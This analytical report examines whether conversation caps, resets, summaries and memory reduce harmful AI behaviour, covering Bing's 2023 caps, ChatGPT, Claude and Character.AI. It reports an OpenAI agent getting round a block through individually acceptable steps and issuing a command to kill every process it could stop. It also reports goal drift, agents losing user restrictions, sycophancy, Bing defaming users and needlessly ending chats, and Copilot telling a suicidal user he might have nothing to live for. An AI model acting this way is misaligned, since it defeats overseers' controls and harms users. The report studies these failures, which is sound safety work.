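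Backlund and Petersson asked whether such breakdowns happen because the context fills up. Their agents could read only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the context was full once it reached that length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context filled on day 51 on average, but its sales stopped on day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped on day 25, long before its context was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

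That test is weak because it compares the averages of nine models instead of following one model as its context fills. Another result points to the opposite conclusion, since agents running on GPT-4o mini did worse when they could read more of their history. The transcripts, however, suggest that what the context contained mattered more than how full it was. Once an agent had written that its business was dead, it kept reading that statement and building on it. A reset would not have prevented the original mistake, but it might have avoided the hundreds of nonsensical messages that followed. Recovery without a reset was possible but slow. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245 and began to work out what had happened only around message 1,081.

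*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 failed attempts by coding agents to repair software, looking for runs in which the agent made confused, repetitive edits or spoiled code that was nearly right. Such a collapse occurred in 21.7% of the shortest quarter of the runs and 63.7% of the longest quarter. These figures don't by themselves show that a cap would help, because an agent that is going in circles takes longer, so the confusion may explain the length. Agents were no more likely to spoil nearly correct code in longer runs, although more steps passed between the good version and the damage.

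*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured *goal drift*, an agent's departure from the goal it was given. All the agents tested drifted to some degree over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, especially when something in their surroundings pushed them toward a different goal. The report links this drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns already present in the context.

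Newer agents are better at keeping to their goals under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent models, told to maximize a hedge fund's profits, mostly kept to that goal. But when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift. They drifted because of the history they inherited, rather than because of a long task of their own. GPT-5.4 was also given a bad history in the test with delusional users.

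### Whether turns, topic or pressure predicts trouble

The studies support different risk curves, and a cap would do different things in each case.

| Study | How the fault changed with length | Likely effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | Rose steeply for six turns, then slowly | Fewer unsafe replies, but some within the first five turns |
| Dongre and colleagues | Flat | Little or none |
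| Lu and colleagues | Rose in emotional and philosophical conversations, hardly changed in coding | Depends on the topic |
| Geng and colleagues | Stated positions leveled off early, actions kept changing | More effect on actions than on opinions |
| Moore, Mock and colleagues | Rose slowly from a high starting level; flattery flat | Prevents the increase, leaves the rest |
| Sterna and colleagues | Fell in most models as warning signs built up | Could delay recognition of a crisis |
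| Backlund and Petersson | Began with a mistake at an unpredictable time, then persisted | Shorter breakdowns, not fewer mistakes |

Turn count is the weakest of the three predictors. About half of the replies to a persistent user were unsafe by the sixth turn, but models showed no lasting trend over eight turns of a writing exercise. In the experiments on the Assistant Axis, conversations with the same maximum length developed differently depending on their subject. When Moore, Mock and colleagues added conversation history to otherwise identical exchanges, about 50 extra turns raised the rate of delusional replies by only four percentage points.

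Pressure from the user produced the fastest changes, both in small open models and in GPT-5. When nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, topic is probably a better guide than length. This ranking is a judgment, because the studies used different models and counted different faults, and none varied length, topic and pressure independently. A better experiment would put the same harmful request to a model in a fresh session, after 40 turns of routine coding questions, and after 40 turns of argument. If the coding questions made no difference, operators would have more reason to look for signs of pressure than to limit everyone's turns.

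## Experiments on fresh starts, reminders and carried-over summaries

A session reset deletes the user's messages along with the model's replies. Experiments that remove, repeat or summarize parts of a conversation help show what each part contributes. Most measure wrong answers rather than harmful ones, because wrong answers are easier to count.

### The same task in pieces or all at once

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from standard tests and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a snowball fight, makes 20 an hour and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages add the facts one at a time. Other tasks included writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents.

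Fifteen models attempted the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, a single message listing all the pieces of that instruction, and a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Scores on the single list averaged 95.1% of those on the original, so splitting the instructions lost little information. In the conversation, models scored 39% lower on average than on the original, and the scores of leading models fell by about the same percentage as those of small ones.

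The models could often still do the tasks, but they became erratic. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace much of this to premature answers. A model fills in the missing facts with guesses, produces a full solution, and keeps building on it after receiving the real facts.

This is close to a test of a reset, because the single list is what a model would read if a user cleared the conversation and restated everything they had said. In another test, on four of the tasks, the simulated user instead restated all the pieces at the end of the old conversation. The newest message then contained the same information as in a fresh session, but the old conversation was still above it.

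| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini score | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Everything restated at the end of the old conversation | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Everything in one message in a fresh session | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Restating everything in the old conversation recovered about half of the loss, while a fresh session recovered nearly all of it. The benefit of clearing the old text is the difference between the last two rows, 14 to 18 points. The true benefit is probably a little larger, because the scores for the old conversation include tasks that the model had already solved before the restatement.

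A cap would not have prevented the loss. In a smaller test, the same two models became much less reliable as soon as a task was split across two messages, and splitting it further, into as many as eight, made little difference. Restating the task in a fresh session helped, but a reset alone leaves the user to do that. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it so far, then taking the result to a new conversation. This is sensible advice for a programming task, but a user with a delusion who follows it will carry the delusion into the new conversation.

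The loss has shrunk in newer models but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4.

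Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants and have not lost any ability. A clear restatement should help whichever explanation is right.

### Which earlier text does the damage

Li and colleagues also replayed finished conversations. They kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then had the same model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (51%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) became failures. Some changes in both directions may be due to chance, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

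Deleting the earlier replies raised the average score across all tasks by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points when the task was to issue commands to other software, but fell by 13 points when the task was to write code, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts.

In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points when the researchers replaced each reply with a single "Acknowledged" and by 6.8 points when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length, so length did not explain the effect. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing, though, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether it mattered. An operator therefore can't clean up a conversation by deleting only its oldest or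 newest part.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real chats from two public collections and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages with different amounts of history. Deleting the whole history made the answers substantially worse, although about 36% of the later messages needed no history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better.

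Earlier replies had spoiled 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers (14%), according to another model that Huang and colleagues used as a judge. In the most common kind of error, the model keeps following an earlier reply when the user wants something else. For instance, when a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version of the code.

Huang and colleagues took the 96 GPT-5.2 errors of the three most common kinds, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the answers again. None of the errors recurred. Regenerating the answers without changing the earlier replies might have removed a few errors, but is unlikely to have removed all of them. It is still unknown whether the same holds for delusional replies. In both studies, ordinary mistakes seem to come from the content of earlier replies rather than the amount of text.

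### Resets on a schedule and resets on a signal

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the fresh start. Their system watches for sudden uncertainty, using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. The entropy of those probabilities is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each word. It is low when the model strongly favors one word and high when many words seem about equally likely. The system averages the entropy over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, it does three things:

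1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request.
2. A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the old conversation, answers that request.
3. The conversation continues from the new request and answer.

Five models scored 56.6% higher on average with this system than in ordinary split conversations. GPT-4o's score on database queries rose from 42.3 to 95.7, slightly above the 91.7 it scored when it received everything at once.

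A conversation cap is more like a reset on a fixed schedule, which Khalid and colleagues also tested, using Llama 3.1 8B. On the software-command task, resets triggered by uncertainty raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets after every five pieces and 4.5 for randomly timed resets, although the latter two methods used more resets. Each task had only 50 questions, so the four-point advantage over the fixed schedule amounts to about two questions. The advantage was larger on database queries, where triggered resets raised the score by 40 points and the fixed schedule by 26, but the triggered system also reset more than twice as often.

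Timing probably matters, but the evidence is limited. Rising uncertainty is also a poor warning sign for some of the worst faults, because a model that fluently agrees with a user's delusion may not be uncertain.

Khalid and colleagues warn that a badly timed or excessive rewrite can lose important details. Their gains came from combining a reset with an automatic restatement, which is more than a typical cap provides.

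### Warning signs that a reset erases

In some conversations, the user's earlier messages are the best evidence that something is wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI published test results for an update to ChatGPT that combined its safety notes with new training to recognize risks that emerge gradually.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
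| Separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These percentages measure how often the model responded as OpenAI intended in difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. They do not measure harm to real users. OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not specify whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had previously responded safely in 40% of cases, a 50% improvement would raise that to 60% if relative, or 90% if in percentage points.

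The results for separate conversations are more relevant to resets, because a model starting a new conversation would normally see none of the earlier warning signs. In a single long conversation, the earlier messages may still be in the context, so the new training could account for much of the gain. The figures for separate conversations don't isolate the effect of the notes either, because OpenAI reported no test of high-risk cases with the new training but without the notes.

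Still, a reset can remove the context a model needs to detect a dangerous request. Suppose a user writes at length about wanting revenge on a former colleague, reaches a conversation cap, and then asks in a new session how to find someone's home address. Without the earlier messages, that is an ordinary question. In the experiment with escalating delusions, too, most models detected a problem only after many days of messages.

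Carrying notes forward creates the opposite risk, that a mistaken note will affect a user's later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so the notes appear to do little harm to ordinary conversations.

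### Summaries and full resets in long-running agents

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice whenever a task no longer fits in the context window. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic compares compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary, with a full reset. After a reset, a new agent starts with an empty context and reads a handoff document that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

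Compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its perceived limit. Full resets solved the problem but added complexity, computing cost and delay. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so the engineer removed the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that workarounds can become unnecessary as models improve. These are reports of engineering experience rather than controlled comparisons, but the warning also applies to emergency limits. An operator who imposes resets because of a fault in one model should check whether the next model still needs them.

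Summaries tend to preserve the task but lose its restrictions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), forcing models to summarize their context barely changed their scores on long tasks. But in records of real coding sessions, the summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant is cleaning up a user's email under a restriction. The summary omits the restriction and describes the job only as deleting promotional and spam messages. In the accompanying test, summaries kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Extracting the restrictions in a separate step and storing them outside the summary preserved most of them.

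Ordinary performance tests can fail to show that an agent has lost a restriction. For example, an agent that has lost the instruction not to touch certain files may finish its task as quickly as before, or faster.

### False beliefs that survive in memory

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often stored memory carries a false belief into a new session. The study used 16 models in Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two programs for running personal assistants. In a five-turn chat, a simulated user made a doubtful claim. The researchers then erased the chat but kept any notes the assistant had chosen to save, and asked three neutral questions in a new session.

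In one case, a user who advises people on tidying insisted that discarding belongings is never right and promoted a method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant noted this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asked for a guide to help clients with a cluttered room, without mentioning the method. The assistant wrote that clients should catalog and keep everything.

When the assistant had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs. When it had not, they still agreed with the claim in 35.6% of runs, because a model can reach the same view without a note. The assistants chose what to save, so the saved claims may have been more persuasive. But among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. Newer models did better overall, though saving a claim still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

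The notes often made a claim sound more certain than the user had. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure, and in 25.0% it left out any sign of where the claim had come from. An opinion that would otherwise have been lost when the conversation ended can become part of the assistant's instructions.

Memory can even be worse than keeping the entire conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They generated short conversations in which a user held a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no earlier conversation.

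On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it received only notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The increase was much smaller on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to what the notes left out. Mem0 mainly recorded the user's statements and dropped the assistant's objections. Replacing its notes with a summary of both sides cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. Mem0's rate was much lower, at 6.9%, when the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation.

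In the split-up tasks, the model's earlier replies were often the problem, but here they contained the correction. Whether deleting them helps therefore depends on who was wrong, which an automatic reset cannot detect.

Stored memories can make almost any model sycophantic under the right conditions. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored memories and found a median failure rate of 97% on questions designed to reveal sycophancy. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoke failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

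Stored beliefs are hard to correct. Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on the model MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on questions about the same subject was 36.3% without any correction. It fell to 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, to 30.3% when the user asked the assistant to correct its notes, and to 27.8% when the assistant was instructed to treat all notes as unverified. In a separate test, strongly instructing the assistant not to save the claim reduced failures to about the level of runs that had saved nothing.

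### What to clear and what to carry over

The most promising approach is to clear the old conversation and begin the new one with the user's request, any restrictions on it, and any serious warning signs. If the user and the model disagreed, the carried-over record should state each one's position. None of these studies tested that combination on harmful behavior.

| Method | What it removes | What it keeps | Evidence |
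|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Everything both sides wrote, including corrections and warning signs | Nothing, unless someone restates it or the software stores it | Restated tasks scored 14 to 18 points higher in a fresh session than in the old one (Laban and colleagues); deleting all history without a restatement made answers worse (Huang and colleagues) |
| Reminder | Nothing | The whole conversation, including bad replies | A full restatement recovered about half of the loss (Laban and colleagues); restating a goal reduced drift by 6% to 12% (Dongre and colleagues) |
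| Summary | Detail, often including the user's restrictions | The main task, and possibly earlier mistakes | Restrictions disappeared six times as often as descriptions of the task (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*); one-sentence summaries of replies often worked as well as the full text (Huang and colleagues) |
| Memory | Most of the conversation, sometimes including the model's objections | Selected facts, beliefs or warning signs | Saved claims influenced 68% of later sessions, against 36% without a note (Mao and colleagues); safety notes combined with new training improved responses in high-risk tests (OpenAI) |

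## What happened when companies capped conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five turns, about ten days after it began letting people try the chatbot. This is the clearest case of an operator using a cap as an emergency control. Companies have since tried break reminders, daily time limits and chats that the model itself can end, but they have published little about how any of these affected the rate of harmful replies.

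### Bing's first ten days

Microsoft built the chatbot on technology from OpenAI and added it to its search engine. *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that more than a million people tried it in two weeks. Most of them liked it, but some posted screenshots of it insulting them or professing its love. In one long conversation it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

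On February 15, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended. It suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought this copying took so much prompting that most people would never see it.

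A reset works well against the first cause because it removes the old questions. It helps much less with the second, because a user who starts the new session angry gives the model the same tone to copy.

Journalists also saw trouble well before the fifteenth question. The Associated Press found Bing getting defensive after a handful of questions about its past mistakes, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, so some of the bad replies may have fit within a five-turn session. Salmani and Lewis later saw a similarly early decline in small models. The NBC DFW article also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

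Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft was already considering less drastic measures, such as letting users restart a conversation or adjust the chatbot's tone. On February 17 it imposed the cap of five turns a session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user cleared the context by clicking a broom icon.

To show that its five-turn cap would bother few people, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If Microsoft counted the messages on both sides, 50 messages is 25 turns, five times the cap. The share of conversations that the cap would interrupt must therefore have been larger than 1%, but Microsoft didn't give it.

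Five turns was also only a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, which left room to loosen the cap later.

### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft began loosening its cap within days. In *The new Bing and Edge*, it attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. It said its internal testing would not typically find such sessions, which was one reason for testing in public. Many users had asked for longer chats, so Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day and promised to raise them further.

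| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| About February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Digital Trends (2023) reported the changes of February 24 and March 8. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) covered the change at the end of March, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) covered the one in June. By then a session could run to 30 turns, twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen problems. The daily limit rose at nearly the same rate, so a person who used every turn could fill ten sessions a day in June, as in February.

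In January 2024, Microsoft removed the limit of 300 chats a day from the free version of Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). That April, it removed the limits on turns per conversation and chats per day for business customers.

Bing still behaved oddly while the caps were in force, though some of the odd behavior took a new form. Shortly after the first increase, a Bloomberg reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful. Bing offered follow-up questions, including how it felt about being a search engine. When the reporter clicked on that one, Bing ended the conversation. The reporter asked whether they had said something wrong, and Bing returned several blank replies, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023).

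Microsoft spent part of the spring correcting this kind of overreaction. In early March, it said it had improved behaviors that had needlessly constrained Bing's replies or made them seem defensive or adversarial. Some of those defensive replies probably came from sessions of six turns or fewer, since the cap had been in place for about two weeks. In April, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin announced that the company had cut the worst category of unexplained chat endings more than threefold (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). The site's writer asked which category he meant and got no answer. This figure is the closest thing to a published fault rate in the episode, but it covers unexplained chat endings, not hostile replies.

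More disturbing replies surfaced a year later. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologized, used three more, and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. When Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all", Copilot told him he had a lot to live for and then suggested, apparently in the same reply, that maybe he didn't.

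Microsoft said users had crafted these prompts to get around its safety systems. Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. Either way, neither exchange seems to have required a long conversation, so even the original five-turn cap would probably have allowed both.

### How much the cap did

O'Brien wrote that Microsoft had curbed Bing's emotional language mostly by limiting the length of conversations. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can check it, because Microsoft didn't publish how often Bing gave odd replies before or after the cap.

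At about the same time as it introduced the cap, Microsoft also added what the programmer Willison called aggressive filters, which cut Bing off when someone encouraged it to discuss its opinions or feelings. Bing began to decline questions about how it worked that it would have answered a week earlier. Mentioning "Sydney", Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot, could end a conversation. A spokesperson said the company had updated the service several times in response to feedback. Within weeks, users could also choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

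Any of these changes could have reduced the number of alarming screenshots. A filter that ends the chat whenever feelings come up would have stopped many declarations of love, with or without a cap. The number of screenshots also depended on how many people were trying to provoke Bing. Reporters and enthusiasts spent the first week doing so, but fewer of them had a reason to spend two hours at it once the story had been told.

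Microsoft could have used its own records to separate these effects. A cap doesn't change what the model reads during the first five turns of someone's first session of the day, so if hostile replies became rarer in those turns after February 17, the filters or other updates caused the drop. When Microsoft raised the limit from six turns to ten, 20 and then 30, it could also have counted the hostile replies in the newly permitted turns. If there were few, the cap was no longer preventing many hostile replies.

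When Microsoft raised Bing's cap on March 8, Yusuf Mehdi, a company executive, said steady engineering progress on quality had given it the confidence to expand its testing. This suggests that the cap may have been useful mainly because it gave engineers a few weeks to work. It also prevented the two-hour sessions Microsoft had seen in the first week, but how many bad replies it prevented is unknown.

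### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI chose a much gentler limit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, it announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The user sees a small window with a note that they have been chatting a while, a question about whether this is a good time to stop, and two buttons, one labeled "Keep chatting". OpenAI didn't say how long a session has to last before the window appears.

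Three weeks later, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It said it would strengthen the safeguards in long conversations and research ways to make them hold across several conversations, rather than impose a cap, which would have been the obvious emergency response. OpenAI had reason to be wary of a fixed cap, because the people it was most worried about were in acute distress and a cap might cut them off just after they had said something alarming.

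In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less frequent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company also wrote a new set of long, difficult conversations, based on real situations and selected because the model was likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations.

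The break reminders probably contributed little to the 65%. OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. The reminders had started 11 days earlier, so both versions had them. The update changed the model, and OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. This fits the finding by Moore, Mock and colleagues that the choice of model mattered more than the length of the history.

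The 95% figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in long conversations in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on such tests don't represent normal traffic. It does give some idea of how many people these failures could affect. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

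OpenAI reported no results for the reminders, such as how many people stop when the window appears or how many click through and carry on for another hour. Even if a reminder gets someone to stop, it doesn't reset the conversation, so the user can come back and continue it.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, uses the same device, requiring a break reminder for minors at least every three hours. A teenager who sends one message a minute would reach turn 180 before the first required reminder. Bing's original cap would have split those turns into 36 sessions, although its daily limit would have stopped the teenager at the tenth. The two rules have different purposes. Three hours is a reasonable interval for reminding a young person to take a break from the screen, but it does little about a model whose replies go wrong in the first half hour.

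### Conversations that Claude can end

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations in its consumer apps. Claude may end a chat only if the user asks it to or after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when someone might be about to harm themselves or others, an exception that isn't possible with a fixed cap on turns.

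The user can no longer send messages in the stopped conversation, but their other conversations stay open and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows this editing so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

Ending a conversation is a weaker control than resetting the session if the user can still edit earlier messages. Suppose Claude ends a conversation at turn 60. If the user rewrites the message from turn 58, the new branch still contains the first 57 turns. This removes the problem if it lies in the last few messages, but if it has built up over the whole conversation, nearly all of it is still in the context.

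Before the release, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in simulations and found that it tended to end harmful conversations when given the ability. The announcement gives no figures for this and doesn't estimate how often Claude would end a real conversation by mistake. Data on what users did after Claude ended a conversation would be even more informative, because an abusive user can open a new chat and start again within seconds.

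Anthropic has moved away from limiting the length of ordinary conversations. Its *Release notes* for November 24, 2025 announce "infinite-length conversations", with some exceptions. Users had been getting errors when a chat neared the end of the context window, and compaction made these much rarer. The errors had acted as an accidental cap, though only very late in a conversation. In July 2026, Anthropic added optional break reminders and quiet hours, so users decide whether they have any limit.

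### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went further than any of these companies, but only for minors. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

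Like any rate limit, the two-hour allowance did not limit the length of a conversation. A user sending one message a minute could take 120 turns a day. The allowance was a large cut for somebody who had been spending six hours a day on the service, but it would have done very little to prevent problems in a model whose replies deteriorate over the first dozen turns.

The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, nevertheless connected the decision to the length of conversations. Mashable reported that he cited OpenAI's acknowledgment that long conversations can become unpredictable, along with unanswered questions about how chatbots affect teenagers over time. He also said the decision would stand however users reacted.

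Character.AI announced its time limit for teenagers and its ban on the same day, so the ban was not a response to the limit failing. The limit was only meant to ease teenagers off the service over four weeks. The ban took effect on schedule, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Character.AI released no comparison of harmful replies, or of teenagers' wellbeing, before and after the limit.

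A ban for minors removes the risk for every minor the company can identify, whether the fault appears at turn one or turn 100, so its effectiveness depends on identifying them. Character.AI said it was introducing a new system for estimating users' ages, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described immediate doubts about how it would work. A 15-year-old who passes for 18 gets the adult service, which has no such limit. It would be useful to know what share of minors the system misses, but Character.AI didn't give a figure when it announced the ban.

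### Judging an agent's whole run

A cap on length makes less sense for an agent meant to work for a long time. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 had disproved a famous Paul Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI paused its internal trial because the model misbehaved, then changed how it supervised the model's runs, but didn't report shortening them.

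OpenAI's earlier controls judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This works when an assistant takes three or four steps and reports back. In the trial, however, the model got around a block through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. An agent that keeps trying for hours can also learn which actions its supervisor lets through. OpenAI concluded that it had to check what a sequence of actions was leading to, as well as whether each action was allowed.

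It therefore built a monitor that checks the run as it happens for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Unlike Bing's cap, the monitor doesn't stop an ordinary run because of its length.

OpenAI found that one of the faults, forgetting instructions, did get worse over long runs. It repaired this by training the model to remember its instructions, and the model then stayed within them for longer.

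OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This is a better test than anything Microsoft published about Bing, because it repeats the same situations with the new safeguards. But OpenAI gave neither the number of situations nor the share of actions caught, and it noted that the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way on a rerun. OpenAI's standard for low severity was also fairly generous. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

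OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had made the first version cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt people less often, but it didn't publish the rate of false alarms. That rate matters as much as the number of actions caught when choosing between a monitor and a fixed limit, because a monitor that pauses every second run disrupts work almost as much as a cap.

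Resets can also hide warning signs from a monitor that sees only the current session. In chat, OpenAI's safety notes partly fill this gap. The remedy is simpler for an agent, because the operator can clear the model's context and still give the monitor a complete record of the run.

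## Why a trading halt might calm or alarm: economic models and laboratory markets

The chatbot companies' records don't show whether stopping a conversation prevents harm or only postpones it. Economists have asked the same question about trading halts since the crash of 1987, and their answers depend largely on why prices were falling.

*Transitory volatility* is price movement that later reverses, because it came from panic, a mistaken order or a temporary lack of buyers. *Fundamental volatility* is price movement that reflects news about what a security is worth. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $80 in ten minutes. If a clerk typed an extra zero in a sell order, a pause gives people time to notice the mistake, and the price should then return to about $100. If the company's only factory has burned down, $80 may be the right price. A pause then only delays the fall, and people who need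 to sell in the meantime can't.

The two kinds of fall look the same on a screen, and many real falls combine them, just as a chatbot's faults can combine accumulated and baseline misbehavior. According to an overview by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, halting trade does harm in most economic models because it keeps prices from reflecting all the available information, though there are exceptions.

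A trading halt is easiest to justify when orders are placed by mistake. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated 1,000 traders in a stock whose true value stayed at 10,000. For a time, the program turned 15% of orders into erroneous sales at the best price any buyer was offering. When the rules were too loose to take effect, the price fell by about 2,050 on average. A circuit breaker that stopped trading after a move of 100 within a set time limited the fall to 315, and a price limit with the same settings did equally well. With a tighter range and a shorter time window, the price fell by 207 under the circuit breaker and 302 under the price limit. The price limit did worse because unfilled sell orders piled up near the limit and hindered a recovery.

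The simulation makes it fairly easy for a halt to succeed. The errors stopped at a fixed time whether or not the market was open, so a halt used up part of the error period. The simulated traders also couldn't anticipate a halt and rush to sell before it.

### How a pause can bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, offer an explanation for why a market can run short of buyers even when its shares are cheap. Suppose a pension fund sells a huge block of shares and the price drops from $100 to $92. An investor who thinks the shares are worth $97 would like to buy, but she doesn't know how many others are about to do the same. If she and many others order at the market price, she may end up paying $99. She could set a maximum price instead, but that order can't adjust to what other trades reveal while it waits,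 and it might go through only because bad news has just made the shares worth less.

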